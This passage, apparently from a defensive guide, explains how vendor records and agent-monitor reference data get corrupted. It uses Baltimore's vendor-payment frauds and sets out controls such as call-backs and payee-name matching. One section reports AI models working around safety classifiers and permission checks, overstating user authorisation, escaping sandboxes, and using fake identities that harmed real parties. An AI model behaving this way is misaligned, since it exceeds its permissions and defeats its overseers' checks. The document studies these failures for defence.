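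#### An old version

A thief can sometimes use an old value instead of creating a false one. Suppose the company discovers a thief's account number on a vendor record and corrects it. If someone later restores a backup made before the correction, the thief's number returns. A digital signature on the file doesn't prevent this, because the old file has a valid signature too.

Dongol describes a hardware token that computes each one-time password from a secret key and a counter. If the token keeps the counter in ordinary storage outside the protected part of the chip, an attacker who controls that storage can restore an earlier value, and the token issues the same password twice. Dongol analysed this as a possible design, so it is weaker evidence than an attack on a product in use. The remedy is to keep the counter where the attacker cannot write to it. For a vendor file or a set of rules,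 the monitor can store the latest version number separately and reject anything older.

Approvals need similar protection. In Agenra, an approval covers one exact call, and the monitor uses it up before the tool runs. A second attempt to send the same report with that approval fails, even if the first didn't go through. But restoring the approvals database to its state before the first attempt would make the approval unused again, so anyone who can restore the database should be listed as one of its writers.

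#### An entry that stays the same while its target changes

The Salesforce case depended on a second weakness. The company kept an allowlist of sites from which its pages could load content, and one of the domains on it had expired. A new owner could register the domain, but nobody had removed it from the list. Salesforce Ben quotes the finders' explanation that such a domain "retains its trusted status while being under malicious control". A log of changes to the allowlist would not have revealed the problem, since nobody had edited the entry. Salesforce regained control of the domain.

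TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that a user needs two permissions, "Customize Application" and "Modify All Data", to edit the list of trusted addresses that Agentforce now enforces. Each entry applies to the customer's whole Salesforce system, so an address that someone adds to display pictures on a page also becomes a permitted destination for the agent. The tracing should include everyone who holds these permissions, the owner of each listed domain, and whoever is responsible for renewing the company's own domains.

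The names of commands have the same weakness. OSV's *GHSA-9ccr-r5hg-74gf* (2026), a vulnerability record from May with a severity of 8.5, covers the command-line version of Copilot. A malicious repository (a store of code and its history) hidden inside a project could make the assistant run an attacker's commands. Fluid Attacks' *Insecure functionality In @github/copilot* describes what appears to be the same flaw and notes that routine commands, such as a request for the project's status, could trigger it. A monitor that allowed the status command by name would have let it run, because the command's text was unchanged. Copilot had no protection against such repositories until the fix.

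In the graph, each allowlist entry therefore needs an arrow from whoever controls its target. For a website, that is the domain's owner, and for a command, it includes anyone who can add files to the folder where the command runs.

#### Shared credentials

When two programs share a login, each can do everything that login permits. A permission screen shows the shared service account as a single writer, and the record's change log probably shows the same account name whether the import job or the agent made a change. Published vulnerability records are a poor guide to this problem because the sharing usually happens in a customer's own set-up rather than in a product. The usual fix is to give each program its own login, with only the permissions that program needs.

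Programs that run together can have the same access even if they don't share a password. Agenra's design forbids the agent to change policy or issue approvals, but Shivakumar and colleagues enforce this boundary within a single running Python program, and they acknowledge that it does not isolate arbitrary Python code. If a builder let the agent run its own code inside that program, the agent might be able to access the monitor's rules. An engineer should therefore check which programs run together as well as which ones share a password.

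### When the agent acts on its own

The attacks above all begin with an outsider who supplies a form entry, a file or a piece of text. An agent may also exceed its permissions without an attacker, perhaps to get around a check that is blocking its task.

The AI company Anthropic has tested a related behaviour, escaping from a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain an agent). Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape in controlled tests.

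That result doesn't show how often an agent would write to its own oversight data. An agent that gets out of a sandbox might only read files, and those files may be unrelated to any monitor. A company's systems may also differ from those tested.

A model may also behave differently in ordinary use than in a test if it recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a separate set of tests, Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, a reviewing model found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If the same thing happened in the sandbox tests, the model might escape more or less often in ordinary use than it did in those tests.

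Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, provides evidence from ordinary work that comes closer to oversight data. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases the model launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. The setting that turns these checks off is reference data in the same sense as Copilot's approval setting, because it determines whether a check takes place. All these cases together made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task. A company that runs agents all day could still encounter such cases fairly often.

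Agents have also affected outside systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with internet access and with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone who submits code to another person's project normally has to persuade its maintainer to accept it. An agent might likewise get a vendor record changed by writing a convincing email to the clerk.

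Incidents this serious seem to be uncommon. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four others, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no more cases as severe, but a company can't learn from that scan whether its own agent can access its allowlist.

The engineer can use the minimum rule to answer that question without estimating how often agents misbehave. This means rerunning the calculation with the agent's own level set to untrusted, the invoices removed, and everyone else set to high. In the payment example, the service account falls to untrusted in the first round and the vendor record falls in the second. If the agent has a separate read-only login and no other path to the vendor record, the record stays at high. An outside attacker could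 still reach the record through the supplier portal, so the company needs both calculations.

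## What vendor record fraud shows about trusted records

Security researchers found most of the flaws described so far by looking for them. Their work shows that a write path exists, but not how often thieves use it or how much they take. Fraud on vendor records gives some idea of both. Accounts departments followed the rule in the $48,200 example long before AI agents existed. They compare each payment with the vendor master file and send the money to the account listed there. A thief who can't get past that check persuades somebody to change the record, and payments to the thief's account then pass the same check.

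Vendor record fraud is also well documented. Because money goes missing, someone has a reason to count the losses, and public bodies sometimes publish investigations detailed enough for readers to trace each approval. Agent monitors are too new to have a comparable history.

### Baltimore's $1.5 million

The city of Baltimore has paid thieves in this way at least three times since 2019. Its Inspector General, Isabel Mercedes Cumming, investigates fraud and waste in the city government, and her report of August 2025 covers the largest theft. Vendors have accounts in Workday, the city's payment software, and staff in the Department of Accounts Payable approve changes to their details. CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds* and Reutter (2025), in *Employee lapses led to a $1.5 million theft by a cybercrook*, describe how the theft unfolded:

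1. In December 2024 the fraudster submitted a supplier contact form with the name of a real employee of the vendor and a personal email address. A city employee approved the form without asking the vendor. The fraudster could then use the vendor's Workday account.
2. In January the fraudster began sending fake voided cheques, which companies use to prove their bank details, and asking for a change of account. The employee who had approved the contact accepted a cheque, which added a new bank account to the vendor's record.
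3. Two other employees approved the bank change. On 19 February one of them made the fraudster's account the active one.
4. The city paid $803,384.44 into that account on 21 February, and the fraudster cashed it immediately. On 10 March the city paid another $721,236.60.
5. On 13 March the fraudster's bank called the city's bank about suspicious activity. City staff then contacted the real vendor, who knew nothing about the new account. The bank froze the second payment and the city got it back, but it never recovered the first.

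The payment monitor from the earlier example would have referred both payments to a person because they exceeded $50,000. But on both dates, that person would have found the fraudster's account on the record.

The fraudster first changed the vendor's contact record, which no payment rule uses, so an engineer who listed only the values in the payment test would have missed it. The contact determined who could act for the vendor in Workday and who would answer the city's questions. After December, an email asking the contact on file to confirm the new account would have gone to the fraudster. Under the minimum rule, the account number was untrusted for weeks before it changed, because a stranger could change the contact record, the contact could request a bank change, and nobody checked either step against information the stranger had not supplied.

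### Why three approvals added so little

Three employees approved some part of the change. For two people who review the same request, the chance that a forgery gets past both is:

P(both miss it) = P(first misses it) × P(second misses it, given that the first did)

Suppose a good forgery fools a careful reviewer three times in ten. If one reviewer studies the documents and a second phones the vendor on an independently obtained number, their mistakes are mostly unrelated. If the second reviewer also misses three in ten, the forgery gets past both about 9% of the time. If both study the same fake cheque, whatever fooled the first will probably fool the second, so the forgery still gets through nearly 30% of the time.

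Baltimore may not have had even that much protection. Reutter reports that the two employees who approved the bank change told investigators they didn't recall seeing a voided cheque. If they never looked at it, their approvals provided no further evidence that the change was legitimate.

The city's deputy comptroller, Erika McClammy, told The Baltimore Banner that the employees had broken no city policy and that the fraudster had supplied all the required documents, including the vendor's tax number. McClammy also said the fraudster had used documents readily available online. Cumming's findings criticize the staff more harshly for missing clues such as the personal email address, but they do not contradict McClammy on the policy. According to CBS News, the policy did not require anyone to phone a vendor about a new contact or bank account, and the department kept no lists of who could sign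 for each vendor. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the city had an approved procedure for turning outside input into trusted data, but the procedure checked that the paperwork was complete without checking that it came from the vendor.

The fraudster's bank knew the account holder's name, which the fraudster had not given the city. The Baltimore Banner reports that the bank flagged the payment because that name did not match the company the city meant to pay. This check did not stop the first payment, which had gone to the same account less than three weeks earlier and which the fraudster had withdrawn.

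City officials at first said that the fraudster had used Starlink, a satellite internet service, to get around a block on logins from certain places. The city's IT office later confirmed that Starlink had played no part. A stricter location block would not have fixed the main weakness, which was that an employee had approved the fraudster as the vendor's contact.

The Comptroller's Office has since required phone calls for all bank changes and a 48-hour wait before changes take effect, among other measures. The wait alone would not have been enough, since 22 days passed between the switch and the alarm. It helps only if someone uses the time to check with the vendor. Similarly, a new automatic alert about a bank change is useful only if it reaches the real vendor, and by January the contact on file was the fraudster.

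### The city's earlier losses

In 2019, a fraudster used one forged form to redirect payments meant for one of Baltimore's vendors. Vendors used the same form to change their bank account and their contact person, so the forgery also replaced the person who might have questioned the new account. According to the Baltimore Office of the Inspector General's *Investigative Report Synopsis* (2020), an employee switched the vendor's payments to an account at a different bank on 30 April 2019, and two deposits totaling $62,377.50 followed.

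The vendor eventually asked about its unpaid invoices, and the city replied that it had paid them. The city's records showed the invoices as paid. The vendor learned that somebody had changed the bank listed for it only after contacting the accounts payable bureau. It complained to the Inspector General on 27 August, almost four months after the change.

Investigators could not immediately tell who had edited the record because the accounting system's audit function was off. The city's finance director warned that turning it on could crash the system, according to Baltimore Brew's *Online thief bamboozles Baltimore out of $62,000* (2020). The director's staff would instead review a monthly report of changes to vendor accounts until Workday arrived. A monthly review would have come too late to stop the first 2019 deposit, which the city could have sent as early as three days after the change.

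In the second theft, someone broke into a vendor's email account and used it to write to the city, as CBS News' *OIG Report* describes. The city changed the vendor's bank details on 21 December 2020 and sent a payment the next day. The receiving bank flagged the transfer as fraudulent and returned the money.

Two weeks later the fraudster asked for another change, to a third bank. This time the request came with a letter and a voided cheque, and somebody claiming to be the vendor's chief financial officer phoned the finance department. Staff did not independently verify the change after the call, and two days after the request the city sent $376,213.10. The bank later froze the account, which by then held $38,730.15.

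A returned payment is strong evidence that the account number is wrong, but in Baltimore it did not prevent the next change to the same record. A company whose alarms cover only payments can make the same mistake, because stopping a transfer leaves the record open to further changes by whoever caused the transfer.

| Theft | What the fraudster controlled first | What the city relied on | Money sent to the fraudster | What raised an alarm |
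|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The contact and the bank account, through one form | The form | $62,377.50 | The vendor complained that it had not received its money |
| 2020–21 | The vendor's email account | Emails, a letter, a voided cheque and an incoming call | $376,213.10 | A bank had already returned an earlier payment |
| 2024–25 | The contact record | A contact form and voided cheques | $1,524,621.04, about half of which the city recovered | The fraudster's bank reported suspicious activity |

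For tracing, the mailbox case differs from the other two because the vendor's email address could have been correct in every file the city kept. The fraudster had taken over the mailbox itself. An allowlisted domain that passes to a new owner has the same weakness. Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, a hospital group, lost much more in the same way. CPA Practice Advisor's *Former CPA Sent to Prison for Laundering $5.3M* reports that a hacker entered a furniture vendor's email system in June 2023, posed as one of its employees and updated the bank account that the hospital group had on file.

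The comptroller's staff told Cumming's office, which had investigated the earlier frauds, that Baltimore may have changed its old accounting system in response to them. Reutter reports that those changes did not carry over to Workday. The head of Accounts Payable also acknowledged that the city had not fully adopted the recommended controls before the department moved to the Comptroller's Office in January 2023. An engineer who replaces a policy engine or agent gateway also risks losing any controls that exist only as settings in the old system.

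### What the wider figures count

No large survey counts changed vendor records separately. Three sets of figures cover related kinds of fraud, but each includes cases in which nobody changed a record.

The most detailed source is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, reported by ACFE members who personally investigated them between January 2024 and September 2025. All are occupational frauds, in which people use their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense, so the report excludes cases like Baltimore's, where an outsider deceived the staff.

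Billing schemes, in which an employee gets the employer to pay a false or improper bill, made up 508 of the cases, or 21%. The median loss was $90,000, and the median scheme ran for 14 months before detection. But the category also includes employees who set up shell companies and employees who charge personal purchases to the firm. Billing through a shell company usually requires adding a false vendor record rather than changing a true one. The payment check relies on false data either way, but a company that watched only for changes to existing records would miss the new one.

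A separate category, cheque and payment tampering, includes schemes that alter the payee. It covered 243 cases, with a median loss of $114,000 and a median duration of 13 months. A case in which an employee redirects a vendor's payments might fall under either category, depending on how the examiner describes it.

ACFE also asked how the fraudsters hid their schemes. They altered transactions in the accounting system in 14% of all cases, created false ones in 19%, and changed the payment method for outgoing payments in 10%. Forging paper documents was more common, at 39%. These groups overlap because one fraudster can use several methods. The figures cover every kind of occupational fraud, so the 14% is not specific to billing schemes. A single vendor record also governs many transactions, so an employee can change the bank account in it and leave every later payment looking normal without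 altering any transaction.

The sample is also limited because certified examiners tend to see cases that an employer thought worth investigating, and 43% of the cases came from the United States and Canada. It excludes frauds that nobody noticed, so the 14-month median applies only to schemes that somebody eventually found. The association does not present its cases as the full range of fraud worldwide.

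The second set of figures covers fraud by outsiders. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints about business email compromise to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. Losses totaled $3,046,598,558, or about $123,000 per complaint. They were $2.77 billion in 2024 and $2.95 billion in 2023, so the total has stayed near $3 billion for three years.

In business email compromise, criminals take over or imitate an email account, phone number or other means of communication to get money transferred to them. They may change a vendor's bank account or send payment instructions to somebody who is about to buy a house. The FBI describes a buyer in Missouri who received false instructions, apparently from the title company, to wire more than $1.3 million. That transaction involved no vendor record. The FBI does not publish a figure for complaints that involved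 a stored record, so the $3 billion indicates the rough scale of all business email compromise and is not an estimate for vendor files. It also includes only the losses that victims reported.

The third figure is the closest in subject but the smallest in scope. In *Protect your vendor master file from fraudsters* (2023), the Washington State Auditor's Office says that governments in the state had reported $6.8 million in vendor-related payment losses since 2021, though some later recovered part of the money. The office describes the typical scheme as a simple request to change a vendor's contact information, payment address or bank details. But "vendor-related" is broader than "caused by a changed record", and the total covers only public bodies in one state up to April 2023.

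| Source | Figure | Cases covered | What else the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACFE | 508 billing schemes, with a median loss of $90,000 | Frauds by insiders that certified examiners investigated | Shell companies and personal purchases |
| FBI | $3.05 billion in 2025 | Complaints of business email compromise | One-off transfers that involved no stored record |
| Washington State Auditor's Office | $6.8 million from 2021 to April 2023 | Losses that governments in one state reported | Possibly other vendor payment frauds, and money later recovered |

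These figures cover different places, periods and crimes, so adding them together would be a mistake. They do support the modest conclusion that vendor payment fraud is common enough for an auditor, a professional body and a police force to track it or similar crimes, and that a typical loss is large enough to justify a phone call before every change to a vendor's bank details.

### An insider who could change the record and trigger the payment

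Kendra Walker worked in accounts payable at Southwestern Energy, a Houston company. Beginning in February 2014, she replaced some vendors' bank details with those of accounts she controlled, then caused the company's system to pay invoices those vendors had never submitted. By February 2015 she had taken $452,025.56 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Energy Company Employee Pleads Guilty to Embezzling*, 2016). Walker pleaded guilty to four counts of wire fraud, and a judge sentenced her to 36 months in prison (Goldberg, *Houston Energy Co. Embezzler Gets 36 Months In Prison*, 2016).

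The false invoices probably help explain why the fraud lasted a year. In the 2019 Baltimore case, the fraudster diverted money that a real vendor was waiting for, and the vendor complained. Walker's vendors had sent no invoices for these payments, so they had no missing money to report. Relying on vendors to report trouble therefore protects a company against diverted payments but does little against false invoices.

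Walker's position let her both change a record and get a payment issued. An agent with credentials for both systems could do the same, and an attacker who can steer that agent wouldn't have to wait for a genuine invoice from the right vendor.

An insider may be able to change a vendor record without permission to edit the file. In another case, the U.S. Department of Justice announced the indictment of a former Tesla employee accused of impersonating a supplier's employee so that Tesla's accounts payable staff would switch the bank details of two suppliers. If the allegation is true, removing that person's access to the vendor file would not have prevented the switch, because the false details arrived by the route meant for suppliers.

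### What carries over to AI agents

People ran the payment checks in these cases, so how far do the lessons apply to an agent and its monitor?

The basic mechanism carries over completely, because a clerk and an agent monitor compare the payment with the same field.

Vendors often have legitimate reasons to update their records. They move banks, hire new staff and change addresses, and the Washington State Auditor's Office lists frequent changes among the reasons vendor files become hard to manage. McClammy said of Baltimore's fraudster that changing account information "is what vendors sometimes do". A monitor therefore can't treat every change as an attack. If a company records 500 genuine bank changes a year and one forgery, a rule that permanently blocks payment after any change would stop 500 honest vendors along with the thief. Agent systems have the same difficulty with their other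 reference data, since people legitimately add sites to allowlists, raise limits and update tool descriptions.

Repeated approval should have the same weakness when agents do the approving, and the weakness may be worse. Clark and Wilson's separation of duties works partly because people find it hard to conspire, since one has to approach the other and risk exposure. ACFE found a median loss of $55,000 when one person committed the fraud, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. These figures are consistent with accomplices defeating controls that stop one person, though larger schemes may instead attract or require more people. Two agents can make the same mistake without conspiring, especially if they run on the same model.

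### Where the comparison weakens

#### Speed and volume

The total a thief can take depends on how fast the money leaves and how long nobody notices:

loss = money diverted per day × days until somebody stops it

The median billing scheme in the ACFE study took about $6,400 a month for 14 months. Baltimore's fraudster received two payments 17 days apart, and the bank raised the alarm three days after the second, which left time to recover it. An agent that processes invoices around the clock could increase the rate of loss without changing how long the fraud goes undetected. At the company in the running example, the monitor can approve up to $200,000 a day by itself. If a fraudulent change there went unnoticed for 22 days, as Baltimore's did, the company could lose up to $4.4 million, provided that the vendor sent enough invoices or the thief could add false ones.

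Criminals already use fast transfers against people. The FBI describes account takeovers in which 50 or more payments went to different accounts at several banks at once. In 2025, its recovery team froze 58% of the money at stake in the 3,900 cases it took up, which included several types of fraud. A burst of payments to many banks would give the team more accounts to freeze in the same short time.

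Attacking an agent may also take less time. The Baltimore fraudster spent months writing to city employees. With an agent that answers every message within seconds, the same exchange could take an afternoon, and a letter that fools one company's agent might fool every company that uses the same product. Both effects are reasonable to expect, but these cases don't demonstrate them. Automation can also help the defender. On every form, a program can compare the domain of a new contact's email address with the vendor's own domain, a check that a tired employee might skip. This would have flagged the personal address in Baltimore, but not a message from a vendor's real mailbox after a thief had taken it over.

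The FBI recorded 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. This count does not help settle the matter, because it does not separate cases where a criminal used AI to write a letter from cases where a company's agent paid the wrong account.

#### Motive

Walker wanted money, but an agent has no personal use for it, so the rate at which employees steal can't be used to predict how often agents will corrupt a record. An agent is more likely to do so because an outsider planted instructions, because it accepted a false document, or because it was trying to get around a check that blocked its task.

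An agent's lack of motive also removes some familiar warning signs. In the ACFE study, 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural red flag, and tips exposed 43% of the frauds, more than any other method. The ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* page lists refusal to take holidays and unusual closeness to a vendor among the red flags with the highest losses. An agent never takes holidays, so that isn't a warning sign, and it has no personal spending for colleagues to notice. Prison sentences, which may deter other clerks, won't deter other agents. Vendors can still complain about a missing payment, but only if they are expecting it.

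#### Logs

Agents appear to have an advantage here, because the surrounding software can record every tool call with its arguments and time. In 2019 Baltimore could not tell from its system who had changed the account. With a complete log, the city could have found out in minutes. For an agent, the log could also show which message it had read just before it proposed the change.

A log helps only if it reaches somebody who acts on it. The U.S. Department of Justice describes a payroll theft in which a company's system logs recorded changes to former employees' bank details. The logs also showed that somebody using one employee's assigned login had reactivated the former employees' profiles and later deleted the records of their payments. The transfers still continued from February 2022 to February 2023, and the company found many of them by going through its banking records. In Baltimore,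 Workday likewise recorded the date of the 2025 change to a vendor's bank details and the employee who made it, but the first warning came from outside the city government.

Even a log that somebody reads every day shows only what changed, not whether the new value is correct. A perfect log of Baltimore's switch would show an approved contact, a request from the vendor's own account, two approvals and a new account number. A genuine change of bank would produce the same entries.

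## Checking a requested change before it enters the record

Since a log can't distinguish a forged change of bank details from a genuine one, a company needs evidence that the requester did not supply. The following procedure collects it before the new account number reaches the field that the payment monitor reads:

1. Hold the request. The new number goes into a separate pending field and the old one stays in force.
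2. Confirm the change with the vendor, through a contact detail that is older than the request and has not changed recently.
3. Ask an outside service whether the account belongs to the vendor.
4. Have a second person check the evidence from steps 2 and 3 as well as the form.
5. Notify the vendor's old contact.
6. Delay or cap the first payments to the new account.

### Holding the request

The hold stops a false change from taking effect before anyone has looked at it. In the payment example, R(vendor) still returns the old account, so the monitor blocks any payment to the new one. Meanwhile, the company can keep paying the old account unless the vendor confirms that the old account has closed.

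The hold fails when a change arrives by a route that skips the pending field, such as the nightly import. An invoice can also amount to a change request if it gives a new account number. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical small business whose agent follows hidden text in an invoice and pays a fraudster's account. If the business treated every unfamiliar account number as a change request, it would hold this invoice too.

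### Calling the vendor back

The Washington State Auditor's Office advises governments to confirm changes by phone, using known, reliable contact information already on file. Such a call defeats both forged documents and a thief who has taken over the vendor's mailbox, since access to the mailbox doesn't let the thief answer the vendor's phone.

Checking that a contact is already on file is not enough, because Baltimore's fraudster became the contact on file before asking for a new account. The company should record when each contact detail last changed and not use any that changed within, for example, the past 90 days. In Baltimore, the switch of accounts came at most 80 days after the false contact form, so this rule would have sent the employee to an older number. Because a thief who knows the rule can wait 91 days, a change of contact also needs its own confirmation from the previous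 contact.

The employee also has to place the call. Software can now imitate a particular person's voice, so recognising the vendor's finance director on the line proves little. A cloned voice doesn't let a thief answer the vendor's phone, so the thief has to call in, or wait for the employee to leave a message somewhere and then "return" the call. The company should accept neither as confirmation. RUSI cites a 370% rise in reports of AI-assisted fraud to the UK's national fraud service, though that figure doesn't show how many cases involved cloned voices.

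A call-back can still fail if the thief gets the phone company to transfer the vendor's number to the thief, or has an accomplice at the vendor. It can also fail if the employee reads out the new account number and asks whether it is right, because a busy person may just agree. Asking the vendor to read out the number is safer.

### Matching the account to its owner

The bank that holds the new account knows whose it is. Payee-name matching lets a payer put a question to that bank before sending money. In the European Union the service is called Verification of Payee, and Euro Banking Association's *A match made in heaven?* (2025) sets out how it works:

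1. The payer gives its own bank the payee's name and IBAN (international bank account number).
2. The payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank.
3. The payee's bank compares the name with its record of the account holder and returns a result.
4. The payer's bank passes on the result, and the payer decides whether to authorise the payment.

For a company, the request can carry an identifier such as a VAT number in place of the name, according to the European Payments Council's *Clarifications about the provision of VOP-services for bulk files*. This avoids spelling mismatches, but only if the payee's bank has the same identifier in its system. Mambu's *Verification Of Payee rulebook digest* explains that if the payee's bank does not answer within five seconds, the payer's bank must report that the check was not possible.

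| Result | What it means | What the payer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name agrees with the bank's record of the account holder | That they agree |
| Close match | The names differ slightly | The account holder's name |
| No match | The names differ too much | A warning that the money may go to somebody else |
| Check not possible | The payee's bank could not compare them or did not answer in time | The same warning, with no evidence either way |

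The scheme sets neither the algorithm nor the threshold for a close match, so the payee's bank decides what counts as one, and one bank may return a close match where another returns no match. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) lists differences in punctuation, word order and legal form (such as GmbH) as examples of close matches. Some banks may also use the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other. "Acme Suplies" is one insertion away from "Acme Supplies". The Euro Banking Association warns that even the difference between "ABC Ltd" and "ABC Limited" can cause a rejection.

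The company should also take the name it sends for the check from the signed contract, because a thief who can change the vendor's name on file can make it match the account. An agent could cause the same problem by accident. In a sample exchange in Modulr's *Sending verification of payee checks*, a request for "Isabelle Marie" returns a close match and the name "Isabelle Marie Dubois". If an agent copied that name into the vendor record and ran the check again, it would get a match, but this would show only that the name the bank returned agrees with the bank's own record.

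### What name matching has achieved and what it misses

The UK's version, Confirmation of Payee, dates from 2019. According to NatWest International's *What is Confirmation of Payee and how does it work?*, it compares the name and account type with the payee bank's records when someone sets up or amends a payee. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that more than 320 organisations offer the service and run over 2 million checks a day.

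The fraud it should affect most has fallen. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts invoice and mandate scams, in which a criminal redirects a payment meant for a legitimate payee:

| | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 4,721 | 3,110 | 2,305 |
| Total losses | £68.8m | £50.3m | £41.3m |
| Losses on business accounts | £43.6m | £35.0m | £28.0m |

Name matching probably caused some of the fall, but these figures can't show how much. Comparable data begin in 2020, after the service started, so there is no earlier period to compare. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have also had to reimburse many victims of scams like these, which gave the firms a reason to stop more of them. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* found that losses from payments that victims were tricked into making fell by about 21% after that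 rule took effect. The rule can't explain the fall before 2024, but public warnings and better fraud detection might.

Evidence from the EU is thinner. Banks in the euro area have had to offer the check since 9 October 2025, and banks in the other member states have until 9 July 2027. The EU-wide figures in the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) cover 2024, before the check began. *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reports 57.4 million checks in about five months. In a survey, 68% of Latvians had noticed the check, and half of those believed such services had helped prevent incorrect transfers, though respondents can't always tell a typing error from a fraud.

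Customers of an Australian bank abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a "no match", according to *Confirmation of Payee passes 150 million checks in year* (Lagonsin, 2026). Just over 10,000 of those payments, about 2%, were going to accounts listed on the country's financial crimes exchange. The rest may include payments to unlisted fraudsters as well as payments with misspelt names.

Name matching misses several kinds of false change:

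- A thief may open an account in the vendor's name with forged papers, or register a company with almost the same name. The bank then truthfully reports a match.
- The account may be outside the scheme. Members should not send requests to banks that don't take part, according to the European Payments Council, so payments to many foreign accounts go unchecked.
- Some accounts collect money for several companies. The bank may check only the main account holder's name, which produces a "no match" for an honest vendor.
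- The payer may never act on the warning. European Union law forbids banks to stop a customer from paying after one, and it lets businesses opt out of the check when they submit payments as a package.

Accounts departments often pay vendors in packages of many payments. When customers upload payment files to the payment company Convera, payments proceed automatically even if the check fails or finds only a close match, according to Convera's *Verification of Payee (VoP)*. A company should therefore run the check when the bank details change, while somebody is still looking at the request. Australian firms already use their service to check new customers and existing records, Lagonsin reports.

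### Giving the second person different evidence

A second approver can catch a clerk who falsely claims to have made the phone call, but only if the approver has the contract that the phone number came from, the phone system's own record of the call, and the name-check result directly from the bank. A form with "vendor confirmed" ticked gives the approver only the clerk's word, which is roughly what Baltimore's approvers had.

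Montgomery County in Maryland found it hard to supply such evidence even after a large loss. Between 2010 and 2017, a senior official in its economic development department took $7.2 million by submitting and approving invoices from a company he had made up. He used a payment code that let the invoices avoid extra scrutiny by the finance department. In response, the county announced that every agreement with an outside organisation would have a unique number, so that finance staff could match each invoice to a real agreement.

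The Montgomery County Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-Up Review to Publication # OIG-19-002* (2021) found that the matching did not work as planned. The payment system had a field for agreement numbers, but the payment data the inspectors examined contained none. Finance staff found the inventory of agreements awkward to search and sometimes asked the departments for the documents instead. When they did, they were checking a department's invoice against documents from the same department, the weakness the official had exploited. Busy approvers will go back to the requester for evidence if a separate source is hard to use.

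### Warning the old contact and limiting the first payments

The notice in step 5 should go to every phone number and email address that the record held before the request, including any replaced in the past year. It can expose a thief who replaced the contact details before making the request, or an employee who made the change without the vendor's knowledge. It fails if the thief controls the old mailbox and deletes the message, or if the old contact has left the company. A lack of reply is therefore not evidence that the change is genuine.

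The delay in step 6 gives the old contact time to object, and a cap reduces the loss if every earlier step has failed. Businesses can't rely on getting lost money back. Victims of invoice and mandate scams in 2025 recovered about 71% of losses on personal accounts but only 38% on business accounts, based on UK Finance's totals.

In the running example, the company could send $500 of the $48,200 and ask the old contact whether it had arrived. If nobody asks, the thief only has to wait for the remaining $47,700. The cap should also apply to the total until the vendor confirms receipt, because UK business cases averaged 1.7 payments each and a limit on the first payment alone would leave the second exposed. This step makes honest vendors wait longer for their money.

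### What Nacha's 2026 rules require

In the United States, Nacha writes the rules for the ACH Network, which carries payroll, vendor payments and other transfers between bank accounts. Its 2026 rules require every business that sends payments through the network, the banks on both sides and the processors in between to monitor for fraud. The first phase began on 20 March and covered all sending banks, along with the largest businesses, processors and receiving banks by payment volume. The second phase removed the volume thresholds in June, as ePayResources' *Phase 2 of Fraud Monitoring Rules in Effect* confirms.

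According to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, each of these parties must have risk-based procedures "reasonably intended to identify" payments that nobody with authority approved and payments authorised under "False Pretenses", where somebody has lied about who they are, whom they represent or who owns the account. A forged change of vendor details counts as False Pretenses. The parties must review their procedures at least once a year, and they can't use a risk assessment to conclude that they need no monitoring.

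The rules leave the method open. They don't require a call-back or a name check, and Nacha mentions controls on changes to vendor payment details only as something a business could include. They also don't require monitoring before a payment goes through, so a company could comply with procedures that detect a theft after the money has left. Nacha acknowledges that monitoring before payment gives the best chance of preventing fraud. The rules don't change who bears the loss.

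The rules do give receiving banks a role in this monitoring for the first time (Nacha, 2026), and these banks have information that the payer lacks. A receiving bank can see that an account is new, or that a payment meant for a company is arriving in a consumer's account. It can then return the money or ask the sender's bank about it.

### Twenty changes a day

Checks that work for one request may be hard to keep up across thousands. Nacha (2026) quotes Thayer Stewart, chief executive of the vendor-software company PaymentWorks, as saying that half of 10,000 vendors will change their information within 12 months. That makes 5,000 changes a year, or about 20 per working day. Stewart gives no source for the figure, and his company sells a product for this problem. The figure covers more than bank account changes, but changes to phone numbers and contacts also need checking because a thief may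 change those first.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 5,000 requests are fraudulent, and that the checks flag 95% of the fraudulent requests and 2% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 | 4,990 | 5,000 |
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99.8 | 109.3 |
| Let through | 0.5 | 4,890.2 | 4,890.7 |

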